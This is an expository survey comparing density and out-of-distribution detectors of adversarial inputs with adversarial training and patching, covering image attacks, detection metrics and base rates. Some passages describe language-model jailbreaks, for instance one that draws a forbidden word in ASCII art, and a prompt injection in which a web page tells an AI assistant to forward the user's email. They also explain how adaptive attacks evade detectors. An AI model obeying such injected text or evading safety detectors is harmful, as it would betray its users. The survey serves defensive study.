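# Detecting adversarial inputs by density or out-of-distribution methods versus adversarial training and patching

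## Adversarial inputs, the two kinds of defence and how success is measured

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. Work on the problem goes back at least to the spam filters of 2004. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to build such inputs for neural networks.

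Defences fall into two broad kinds. A defender can try to detect and reject adversarial inputs, assuming that they lie outside the region ordinary inputs occupy. Alternatively, the defender can change the model, either by training it on attacks or by repairing each weakness after someone finds it. The two are hard to compare. A 95% detection rate, for example, means little unless the reader also knows what the attacker knew about the defence and how many ordinary inputs the detector flagged.

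### An altered photograph and a disguised request

The standard example comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph and shifted every pixel value by the same tiny amount, up or down, choosing for each the direction that increased the error of a classifier called GoogLeNet. People cannot see the difference, but the classifier's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The recipe is

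x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and J the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the error rises; the method keeps only the sign and takes a step of size ε. Here ε was 0.007, roughly the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. If a unit in the network has n inputs with weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the unit's total by εmn. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see add up to a large change in the total.

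The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an ordinary input, measured by a chosen distance. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list three common distances: L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Real attackers don't have to stay within a budget. The budget is useful mainly because it settles the right answer. If the change is small enough, a panda is still a panda, so researchers can score thousands of attacks without looking at them.

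Language models have no such agreed distance. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In one attack that NIST describes, the attacker draws a forbidden word in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot supplies harmful information that it withholds when the word appears in plain English. The two prompts mean the same thing even though they look very different.

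In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model handles for someone else, such as a line on a web page telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward the user's email. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a document or website rather than the chat window. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) calls the underlying problem "instruction-boundary confusion" and distinguishes it from harmful text. A detector that looks for strange inputs has difficulty with these attacks because a sentence like "forward this email to the accounts department" is ordinary, and only who wrote it and where it appears make it an attack.

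### What the defender can do

One defence is to flag inputs that are unlike ordinary data. The defender fits a density, a function that measures how concentrated the probability of ordinary data is around a point, or uses some other score for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that do not come from the distribution the model learned from. The main appeal of this approach is that it needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before.

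The other options all start from known attacks. The defender can train a detector to flag inputs that resemble them. Adversarial training adds attacks, paired with the correct answers, to the model's own training data, usually computing new ones at each step. Patching changes the model or its filter after a particular attack has appeared, so that this attack stops working. Work on language-model agents, such as *PVDetector* (2026), commonly divides defences into detection-based and prevention-based, and counts adversarial training as prevention-based.

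Detection and adversarial training are not entirely separate. Carlini and Wagner describe a detector by Grosse and colleagues, who generate attacks on a classifier with N classes and then retrain it with those attacks in an extra class, N + 1. Adversarial training could use the same images, but it would label an altered image of a panda "panda" instead of "attack".

Network security faced a similar choice decades earlier. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, distinguishes anomaly detection, which flags anything unusual for a user or machine as suspect, from signature detection, which searches for patterns of bad behaviour defined in advance. NIST's 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* gives a signature for a known piece of malware: an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called "freepics.exe".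 An attacker can evade it by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". An anomaly detector might instead learn that web traffic normally takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours and raise an alarm when the share climbs well above that. It may catch new malware, but it also raises an alarm at a harmless monthly file transfer that did not occur while it was learning what is normal.

Attackers adapted to both signature-based and anomaly-based detection. Axelsson pointed out that vendors cannot keep commercial signatures secret, so capable intruders will vary their methods to avoid matching them. If an anomaly detector keeps updating its model of normal activity, an intruder can start with a little malicious activity and increase it slowly until the detector has learned to accept it.

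The trade-offs carry over to language models fairly directly. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), rules that match known attack wording are fast and precise but miss paraphrases, while trained classifiers handle paraphrases better but wrongly flag legitimate questions about attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows one reason for these false alarms, which is that the words a simple classifier weights most strongly towards "injection" include "tool", "system" and "instructions". Density scores correspond to anomaly detection, while patches and attack-trained filters correspond to signatures. Adversarial training fits neither category well. It covers every attack within a budget that the training procedure can find, which is much more than a list of past attacks, but it gives no particular reason to expect protection against a different kind of attack.

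### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner sort attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the unprotected model and does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows which kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but does not have the detector itself. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and build inputs that fool it, and these inputs often fool the original too. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector, including its parameters.

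NIST uses the related terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for how much an attacker knows about the whole system. These don't correspond to Carlini and Wagner's categories, because their zero-knowledge attacker has complete access to the classifier and is unaware only of the detector. A black-box attacker can also learn about the classifier by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. NIST reports that recent methods that rely only on such queries typically need fewer than 1,000 of them to evade a classifier.

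An attack is oblivious if the attacker made it without regard to the defence, and adaptive if the attacker designed or optimised it against that defence in particular. The step from one to the other can be short. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where the first term keeps the image close to the original, ℓ is small when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and c balances the two. To make the attack adaptive, the attacker rewrites ℓ so that it is small only when the classifier is wrong and the detector stays silent. How one rewrites it matters a great deal. They found that the obvious choice often made a defence look considerably stronger than it was, so the word "adaptive" in a paper does not by itself mean that the test was hard.

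In tests of this kind, a successful attack shows that the defence fails against anyone with the same knowledge or more, but a failed attack does not show that the defence is secure, because someone may find a better attack. The oblivious test is a useful first check because a detector that cannot stop a zero-knowledge attacker will not stop better-informed ones either. Passing it is some evidence that the detector stops attackers who cannot or do not bother to adapt, but very little evidence that it stops those who do.

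### Measures

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold for flagging inputs raises both rates. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

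AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it averages over many thresholds that no operator would choose. Operators usually need a low false positive rate, and detectors can perform poorly under that constraint. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) pooled several prompt-injection benchmarks and found that every detector caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks when the threshold allowed 1% false positives.

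The false positive rate also depends on which ordinary inputs one counts. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a filter called Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests that the testers had written in the form of a jailbreak. The second figure would presumably be much lower on everyday traffic, but a detector that reacts to form alone will always wrongly flag some group of innocent users.

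For a classifier without a detector, clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it gets right, and robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines the underlying quantity, robust risk, as a worst case, in which the classifier fails on an input if any point within distance ε of it gets the wrong label. Experimenters can't test every point in that region, so without a proof, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, which a stronger attack could lower.

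A system with both a classifier and a detector should be measured by the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through. Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 attacked images. With that 90% detection rate, the attacker's success rate can be anywhere from zero, if the classifier labels the remaining 100 correctly, to 10%, if it mislabels all of them.

Tramèr's version of this measure is the robust risk with detection. The system fails on an input if it gives a wrong label to any altered version within the budget, or if it rejects or mislabels the original. Without that second condition, a detector that rejected everything would get a perfect score. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a penalty for rejecting altered inputs, and this penalty never increases as the alteration grows.

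The same point applies to language models, where many attempted attacks would fail even with no defence. *BASIS* (2026) therefore measures the share of breaches that a defence rejects, where a breach is an attack that works on the undefended model. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), 39% to 44% of the attacks that two production detectors missed worked against the target model, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught. These results give no evidence that detectors miss mostly weak attacks.

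### When attacks are rare

Suppose that 100,000 inputs reach a system and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 95 attacks. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Of 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or just under 2%. The general formula is Bayes' theorem: with p the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

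pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Since p is small, F controls the result. The table keeps the 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs and varies the detector.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | about 100 | 41% |

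Catching every attack barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A detector that misses 30% of attacks but rarely flags ordinary users does far better on this measure. Axelsson made this argument for a small computer network with two intrusions a day among a million log records. If each intrusion touches ten records, even a detector that misses nothing needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The only anomaly detectors for which he could find results had false positive rates at least ten times higher. The best signature detectors came close to the required rate, but their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks.

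Current detectors also lose precision as attacks become rarer. The best fine-tuned detector in *PIDS-Bench* has a precision of 89% when one input in ten is an injection, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 produces about twelve false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not change with the base rate.

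Whether low precision is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests that calling a customer back before a large bank transfer may justify many more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. The base rate of attacks is also uncertain, and an attacker can raise it at will.

An adversarially trained model doesn't flag inputs, so it has no detection precision to measure, but the training can lower its accuracy on clean inputs. In the example above, a loss of five percentage points would mean about 4,995 more wrong answers on the 99,900 ordinary inputs, the same number that the detector wrongly rejects. Tramèr's definition counts the two errors equally, but a wrong answer may be worse in practice, since a person whose input the system rejects at least knows that something went wrong.

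## How density and out-of-distribution scores work, and how they do against oblivious attacks

A density detector requires a space in which to measure inputs, a description of where ordinary inputs lie in that space, and a threshold. The space can be the raw pixels, but most image detectors use a hidden layer of the classifier, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Later layers tend to place images of the same class close together, so a fairly simple density can describe them.

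Researchers developed the main scores between 2017 and 2020 on image classifiers that are small by today's standards. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, but the scores are still used. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), for example, calls Mahalanobis distance a standard score and applies it to a language model's features to flag jailbreaks.

The same few attacks recur in these tests. The gradient-sign attack is the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the basic iterative method repeats it in small steps. DeepFool searches for the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes. The saliency-map attack makes large changes to a few influential pixels, and Carlini and Wagner's attack solves the optimisation problem given earlier. The usual datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of animals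 and vehicles).

### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the idea that natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along the surface can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. An attack changes the classifier's answer without changing what the picture shows, so they assume the attack pushes the image off the surface.

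To measure this, they let the classifier choose a class t for the new image x. They then compare the image's features φ(x), taken from the last hidden layer, with those of the training images xᵢ in class t:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

A training image adds nearly 1 to the sum if it is close to x and almost nothing if it is far away. The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close. If σ is too small, the density has gaps between neighbouring training images, and if it is too large, the density loses detail. If the classifier labels a panda as a gibbon, the detector compares the image with real gibbons and treats a low sum as suspicious.

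Feinman and colleagues followed several digits through the basic iterative attack. The density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. The attack therefore moves the image towards the wrong class, and the detector works only if the image stops short of the region where that class's real images lie.

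For images that come too close, they added a second score. Dropout means switching off a random part of the network. They ran each image through the network T = 50 times with different parts switched off and measured how much the output vectors ŷᵢ varied around their mean ȳ:

U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ

A high value suggests that the image lies where the network's prediction is unstable, for instance near the boundary between two classes. The assumption is that adversarial images lie there too.

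A logistic regression combined the two scores. The non-adversarial test images included some with random noise of the same size as the attack, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting noise. The AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. For individual attacks, it ranged from 0.722, for the gradient-sign attack on CIFAR-10, to 0.999, for a long run of the iterative attack on SVHN.

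The weakest of these results arose because the gradient-sign attack on CIFAR-10 lowered the density of only 70% of images, so the other 30% looked at least as ordinary as the originals. Dropout uncertainty depended heavily on when the attacker stopped. When the iterative attack ended as soon as the label changed, uncertainty rose in 83% of CIFAR-10 images. When it continued well past that point, uncertainty rose in only 4%, although density fell in 99%.

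### Mahalanobis distance

Features usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and ordinary distance doesn't account for this. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction.

Suppose ordinary inputs have two features with mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) is a²/4 + b²/0.25. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of ordinary inputs have a squared distance below 5.99.

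| Point | Ordinary distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Ordinary inputs at least this far out | Result at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 32% | passes |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 2.25/0.25 = 9 | 1.1% | flagged |

The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it lies three standard deviations out in a direction where the data hardly vary, while the first is only one and a half standard deviations out. An attacker who can move an input to (3, 0) gets it past the detector, regardless of how the classifier labels it.

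Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this to a classifier's features f(x). They computed a mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and scored an input by its closest class:

M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

A strongly negative score is suspicious. The formula models the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues showed that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's output layer. This result supports the Gaussian model better near the middle of each cloud than at its edge, where a detector has to set its threshold. The score detects attacks that move features in directions where ordinary images vary little.

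Lee and colleagues refined the method in two ways. Before scoring an image, they moved it a small step in the direction that raised its score, which in their experiments widened the gap between ordinary and abnormal inputs. They also computed the score at several layers and took a weighted sum. In one test, they showed images of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of CIFAR-10 images, the full method flagged 96% of the house numbers, while a detector based on the network's confidence flagged 32%. They used examples of attacks to set the weights in the sum, so their results on attacks appear further below.

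### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, point out that density can miss differences in how the data is arranged around a point. They illustrate this with an ordinary point and an attacked point that have the same kernel density, the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance and the same average distance to those neighbours. The two points differ in how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

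If data lie evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵐ. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) runs this reasoning backwards and estimates m from the distances r₁ to r_k between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

If a point's four neighbours are at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its estimated dimension is 1.7. If they are at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the estimate is 10.5. The second estimate is higher because most of a point's neighbours are almost equally far away in a high-dimensional space. In the example Ma and colleagues drew, the ordinary point scores about 1.5 and the attacked point about 4.4.

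Ma and colleagues assumed that attacks move images off the surface where ordinary images lie, in one of the very many directions possible when every pixel can change. A point just off the surface would then have neighbours from several classes, which together spread over more dimensions than any one class does. For each layer of the network, they estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from an image's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 ordinary images. They then trained a logistic regression on these estimates to separate attacked images from ordinary and noisy ones.

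LID detected Carlini and Wagner's attack with an AUROC of 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN. Ma and colleagues also tested their own version of Feinman and colleagues' detector, which reached 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907 on the same datasets. LID did worst on the simplest attack, the gradient-sign attack, with an AUROC of 0.824 on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues ran all the attacks at default settings and said that stronger versions might exist.

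How well LID detects attacks depends on the attack settings. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied how confidently the network assigned the wrong label to attacked images, and separately tested attacks computed on a different network. They reported limitations in both cases and called LID ineffective in the second. Neither kind of attack was adapted to the detector, so LID can fail even against oblivious attacks.

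### Softmax confidence and energy

Two cheaper scores use only the classifier's final outputs. A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, here written z_c. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities, and the largest of them is the classifier's confidence:

confidence(x) = max_c exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Lee and colleagues set out to improve on a baseline that flags inputs the network classifies with low confidence. The baseline assumes that the network is less confident on abnormal inputs. This is a poor assumption for attacks, because many of them raise the wrong class's probability as far as possible.

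The energy score keeps some information that softmax throws away:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

An input with high energy is suspicious. The logarithm of the confidence equals the largest logit plus the energy, so an input whose logits are all small can have the same confidence as one with large logits, even though its energy is higher. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares an ordinary image with an out-of-distribution image of a house number. Their confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, which no practical threshold would separate, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

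*ETran* (2023) explains that one can define a density p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where E(x) is the energy and Z is a constant, so ranking inputs by energy is equivalent to ranking them by this density. However, ordinary classifier training does not make p(x) match the real distribution of images. For example, a two-class network gives the same probabilities with logits 10 and 2 as with logits 5 and −3, so a training loss that depends only on the probabilities is the same for both, even though the energies are about −10 and −5.

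Energy shares part of confidence's problem. It is never higher than minus the largest logit, so an attack that raises the wrong class's logit far enough will always produce an energy as low as an ordinary input's. The house number in the example above was unusual but not designed to fool the network, so it doesn't show how energy handles such an attack.

Later work on out-of-distribution inputs has produced many variants. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists, among others, the largest logit on its own and the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in feature space. Both rely on assumptions similar to those already described.

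### The likelihood of a generative model

All the scores so far depend on the classifier under attack. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, modelled the images directly. They trained PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from those before it, on unaltered images only. Multiplying the predictions gives a likelihood for the whole image:

p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

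Because the product is extremely small, researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). A higher value means a less likely image.

To set a threshold, Song and colleagues ranked a new image among the N training images. If R of them are no more likely than the new image, its p-value is

(R + 1) / (N + 1)

With 50,000 training images, for example, an image that is at least as likely as only 499 of them has a p-value of 1%. A defender who rejects every image with a p-value below 1% should reject about 1% of ordinary images, if the model assigns similar likelihoods to new images and training images. Song and colleagues found that this held approximately on CIFAR-10.

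They hypothesized that adversarial inputs lie mainly where the training distribution has low probability, whatever the attack or classifier. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with the gradient-sign, iterative, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacks systematically lowered the images' likelihoods under PixelCNN, even though it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Detection worked better on the gradient-sign and iterative attacks, which make larger changes, than on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

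Harmless random noise of the same size also made images look improbable, although the classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right, compared with 92% of clean ones. The score therefore detects small alterations in general, and using it would presumably mean rejecting many harmless images from a noisy camera. Song and colleagues also note that changes that raise an image's likelihood are much harder to detect.

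They used the same model to "purify" images before classification by moving each one towards a more probable image nearby. Without adversarial training, this kept accuracy at 46% under the strongest attack they tried at this budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported that an attack aimed at the purification step cut accuracy to 9%.

### Detecting the regions of known attacks

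The other way to build a detector is to model the attacks as well. Let p(x) be the density of ordinary inputs and q(x) the density of attacks. The detector flags an input when the likelihood ratio

q(x) / p(x)

exceeds a threshold. If both densities are correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, guarantees that no other detector with the same false positive rate catches more of these attacks. In practice few people estimate the two densities separately. A classifier trained to separate attacks from ordinary inputs learns the ratio directly, up to a constant that depends on the mix of examples. A detector that uses p(x) alone is the special case in which q(x) is the same everywhere, as if attackers chose their inputs at random.

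The defender can't estimate q(x) from ordinary data, so they have to collect or generate attacks, and the estimate describes only the attackers who produced them. Suppose there is a single feature, which follows a Gaussian with variance 1 and has mean 0 for ordinary inputs and mean 3 for known attacks. The likelihood ratio rises with x, so at a 5% false positive rate the likelihood-ratio detector flags everything above 1.645. A density detector with the same false positive rate flags anything more than 1.96 from 0 in either direction.

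| Where the attacks are centred | Likelihood ratio fitted to attacks at 3 | Density of ordinary inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the known attacks) | 91% caught | 85% caught |
| −3 (a new attack) | almost none caught | 85% caught |
| 0 (among ordinary inputs) | 5% caught | 5% caught |

A detector built with knowledge of the attacks does six percentage points better, but it fails when the attackers move to the other side. Its AUROC against the new attack is 0.017, far worse than random guessing. Its false positive rate does not change, because that rate depends only on p(x) and the threshold, so a defender who monitors false alarms gets no warning. Neither detector works if the attacks lie among ordinary inputs.

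In the original experiments, Feinman, Ma, Lee and their colleagues all started from measures of ordinary data, then used attacks to learn how to weight them. Feinman and colleagues had criticised an earlier detector for relying on training attacks that might be only a small part of what attackers could do, but they trained their own logistic regression on every attack in their test.

To test detectors whose training attacks are out of date, Ma and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 using only the gradient-sign attack, then tested them on other attacks. Against the long iterative attack, dropout uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.027. The detector had learned to treat unstable predictions as a sign of attack, but 50 attack steps moved the images so far past the class boundary that the network's predictions were steadier than on ordinary images. Kernel density scored 0.897 and LID 0.916.

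Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives two AUROCs. The first is for a detector trained on the same attack it faced, and the second is for one trained only on the gradient-sign attack.

| Score | Iterative attack | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with softmax confidence | 0.823 / 0.162 | 0.811 / 0.768 | 0.559 / 0.563 |
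| LID | 0.963 / 0.954 | 0.885 / 0.719 | 0.822 / 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.996 / 0.989 | 0.916 / 0.781 | 0.958 / 0.939 |

On another network, a DenseNet, kernel density with softmax confidence fell from 0.968 to 0.031 on the iterative attack. Mahalanobis distance transferred best but still did considerably worse on DeepFool. The attacks also differed only mildly, since all four follow the classifier's gradients and were public when the detectors were built.

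### An independent retest

The original papers used their own choice of networks and attack settings, so a comparison by other researchers is useful. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, retested eight detectors against attackers who did not know a detector existed. They counted only attacks that had fooled the classifier. The two detectors that had done well in the earlier papers had the advantage of being trained on the attack used to test them.

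On CIFAR-10, kernel density with dropout uncertainty caught 46% of attacks at a false positive rate of 3.9%, and LID caught 67% at a false positive rate of 10.0%. These figures are averages over 18 attack settings in which the attacker had full access to the classifier. If one input in a thousand were an attack, about 1% of either detector's alarms would be correct.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. Kernel density with dropout uncertainty caught 99.9% of images from one strong iterative attack but only 0.08% from a large gradient-sign attack. In the second case, the trained detector flagged almost nothing, whether adversarial or ordinary. NIC had the best average detection rate, 79% at a false positive rate of 10%. It models the activity of each layer on ordinary images and needs no examples of attacks. This is modest support for the idea that a detector built from ordinary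 data can do as well as one trained on attacks.

These figures are much worse than the AUROCs in the original papers suggest. Part of the gap comes from reporting detection rates at a single threshold instead of AUROC. The networks and attack settings also differed, and results vary so widely between attacks that the settings probably explain much of the gap.

These experiments cannot establish that adversarial inputs have to lie away from ordinary data. The attack algorithms searched for a wrong label and, in most cases, a small change. They were not rewarded for keeping density, LID or energy at ordinary values, so the results only describe where these particular algorithms happen to stop. For example, the two versions of the iterative attack differ only in when they stop, yet they had opposite effects on dropout uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner later evaded the kernel density detector by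 adding its score to what their attack minimised.

### Density in the features of a text classifier

The same approach works on text, at least against attackers who don't try to evade it. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studied attacks that replace words in a review or news story to make a classifier mislabel it, while keeping the meaning roughly the same. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, two language models widely used for such tasks at the time.

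Yoo and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class's features, much as Lee and colleagues had done, but used no examples of attacks. With 768 features, the plain fit was unreliable because some directions had variances of around 10⁻¹². Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so a meaningless difference in such a direction can dominate the score. They therefore reduced the features to the 100 most informative directions and estimated the covariance from a central subset of the training examples that excluded outliers.

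Yoo and colleagues tested four attacks on four datasets, giving 30 usable combinations of dataset, attack and model. Their detector had the highest AUROC in 29 of them, ahead of the plain Gaussian fit, a detector based on rare words and one based on how predictable the text is. On IMDB film reviews, with a median length of 161 words, it caught between 88% and 99% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate. On SST-2, where the median is 16 words, it caught between 48% and 74%. They suggest that the shorter texts may explain the drop.

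They say that the 10% false-positive standard should become stricter as methods improve. They also tested an attacker who knew that the detector relied on features. After the label had flipped, this attacker kept changing words to bring the text closer to the wrong class. This lowered the AUROC on the film reviews by between 0.03 and 0.05, even though the attacker had no access to the model's parameters.

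## Why densities are hard to estimate and why an exact density may not be enough

A density detector works only if the defender can estimate the density of ordinary inputs and the inputs it should reject have low density. Both conditions are doubtful for images, and the second can fail even if the defender knows the density exactly.

### How many samples a density estimate needs

Suppose a statistician knows only that a density is smooth. From n samples in d dimensions, the best possible estimate has a squared error that shrinks like

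n^(−2β/(2β+d))

The error here is the squared difference between the estimated and true densities, added up over the whole space. β measures smoothness and is roughly the number of well-behaved derivatives the density has. With β = 2, the density has a slope everywhere, and the slope changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024) credits the rate to Stone's 1980 and 1982 papers. The rate describes the worst case, so some densities are easier to estimate, but no method can beat it on every density of that smoothness.

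With β = 2 and all constants set to 1, reaching an error of 0.1 requires 10^(1+d/4) samples. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives a formula of the same form.

| Dimensions | Samples needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 10 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 1 million |
| 100 | 10²⁶ |
| 3,072 (the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image) | 10⁷⁶⁹ |

By this formula, the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would be enough for 14 dimensions. Setting the constants to 1 also understates the number of samples needed. McDonald (2017) showed in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* that when d is not fixed, the worst-case error includes an extra factor that grows with d. With the remaining constants again set to 1, this factor raises the number of samples needed for 100 dimensions from 10²⁶ to 10¹²⁶.

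A defender who assumes a particular shape for the density needs far less data, but the estimate can be only as accurate as that assumption. McDonald gives the error under such an assumption as about d/n, so 1,000 samples would be enough in 100 dimensions. The smaller data requirement is a practical reason to fit Gaussians, as Lee and colleagues did for images and Yoo and colleagues did for text.

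### Are images simpler than their pixel count suggests?

The usual reply is that the worst case doesn't apply to images. If images lie near a low-dimensional surface, as Feinman and colleagues assumed, the surface's dimension replaces d in the formula, and estimating the density on a 20-dimensional surface would take about a million images. Generative models also produce convincing pictures, which would be surprising if learning the density of images were hopeless.

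Images could also be easier if distant pixels are independent given the pixels between them. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) makes this assumption, and the error rate then depends on the size of the largest group of directly related pixels rather than the size of the image. The assumption seems reasonable for texture but is harder to believe for objects, since the position of one of a dog's ears helps predict the position of the other.

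Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, tested how much data a density model needs in practice. They split a set of 64 × 64 greyscale photographs in two, trained a model on each half, and compared the densities the two models gave the same images. With 100 training images per model, the densities differed greatly. With 100,000 per model, they were nearly identical, although the worst-case formula gives a requirement of 10¹⁰²⁵ images at this size. Guth and colleagues point out that this agreement does not prove the densities are accurate, because both models could share a bias.

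Guth and colleagues also measured how many dimensions images occupy locally. The number ranged from very few to nearly all 4,096, depending on the image and the size of the neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods were low-dimensional around plain images and high-dimensional around densely textured ones. They conclude that these dimensions are still too high to explain why so few images were enough. The reply is right that images are much easier than the worst case, but low dimension doesn't seem to be the whole reason.

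Feature spaces have fewer dimensions than pixel spaces, but still many by the standard of the formula. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 features, and Yoo and colleagues reduced theirs to 100. Density estimation in these spaces therefore also has to rely on structure beyond smoothness.

### House numbers that score higher than photographs

If a generative model has learned the density of its training images, it should assign low density to images of something else. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Glow, which converts an image into a vector z through a series of invertible steps. The vectors should follow a standard Gaussian, and Glow can compute the exact density it assigns to any image.

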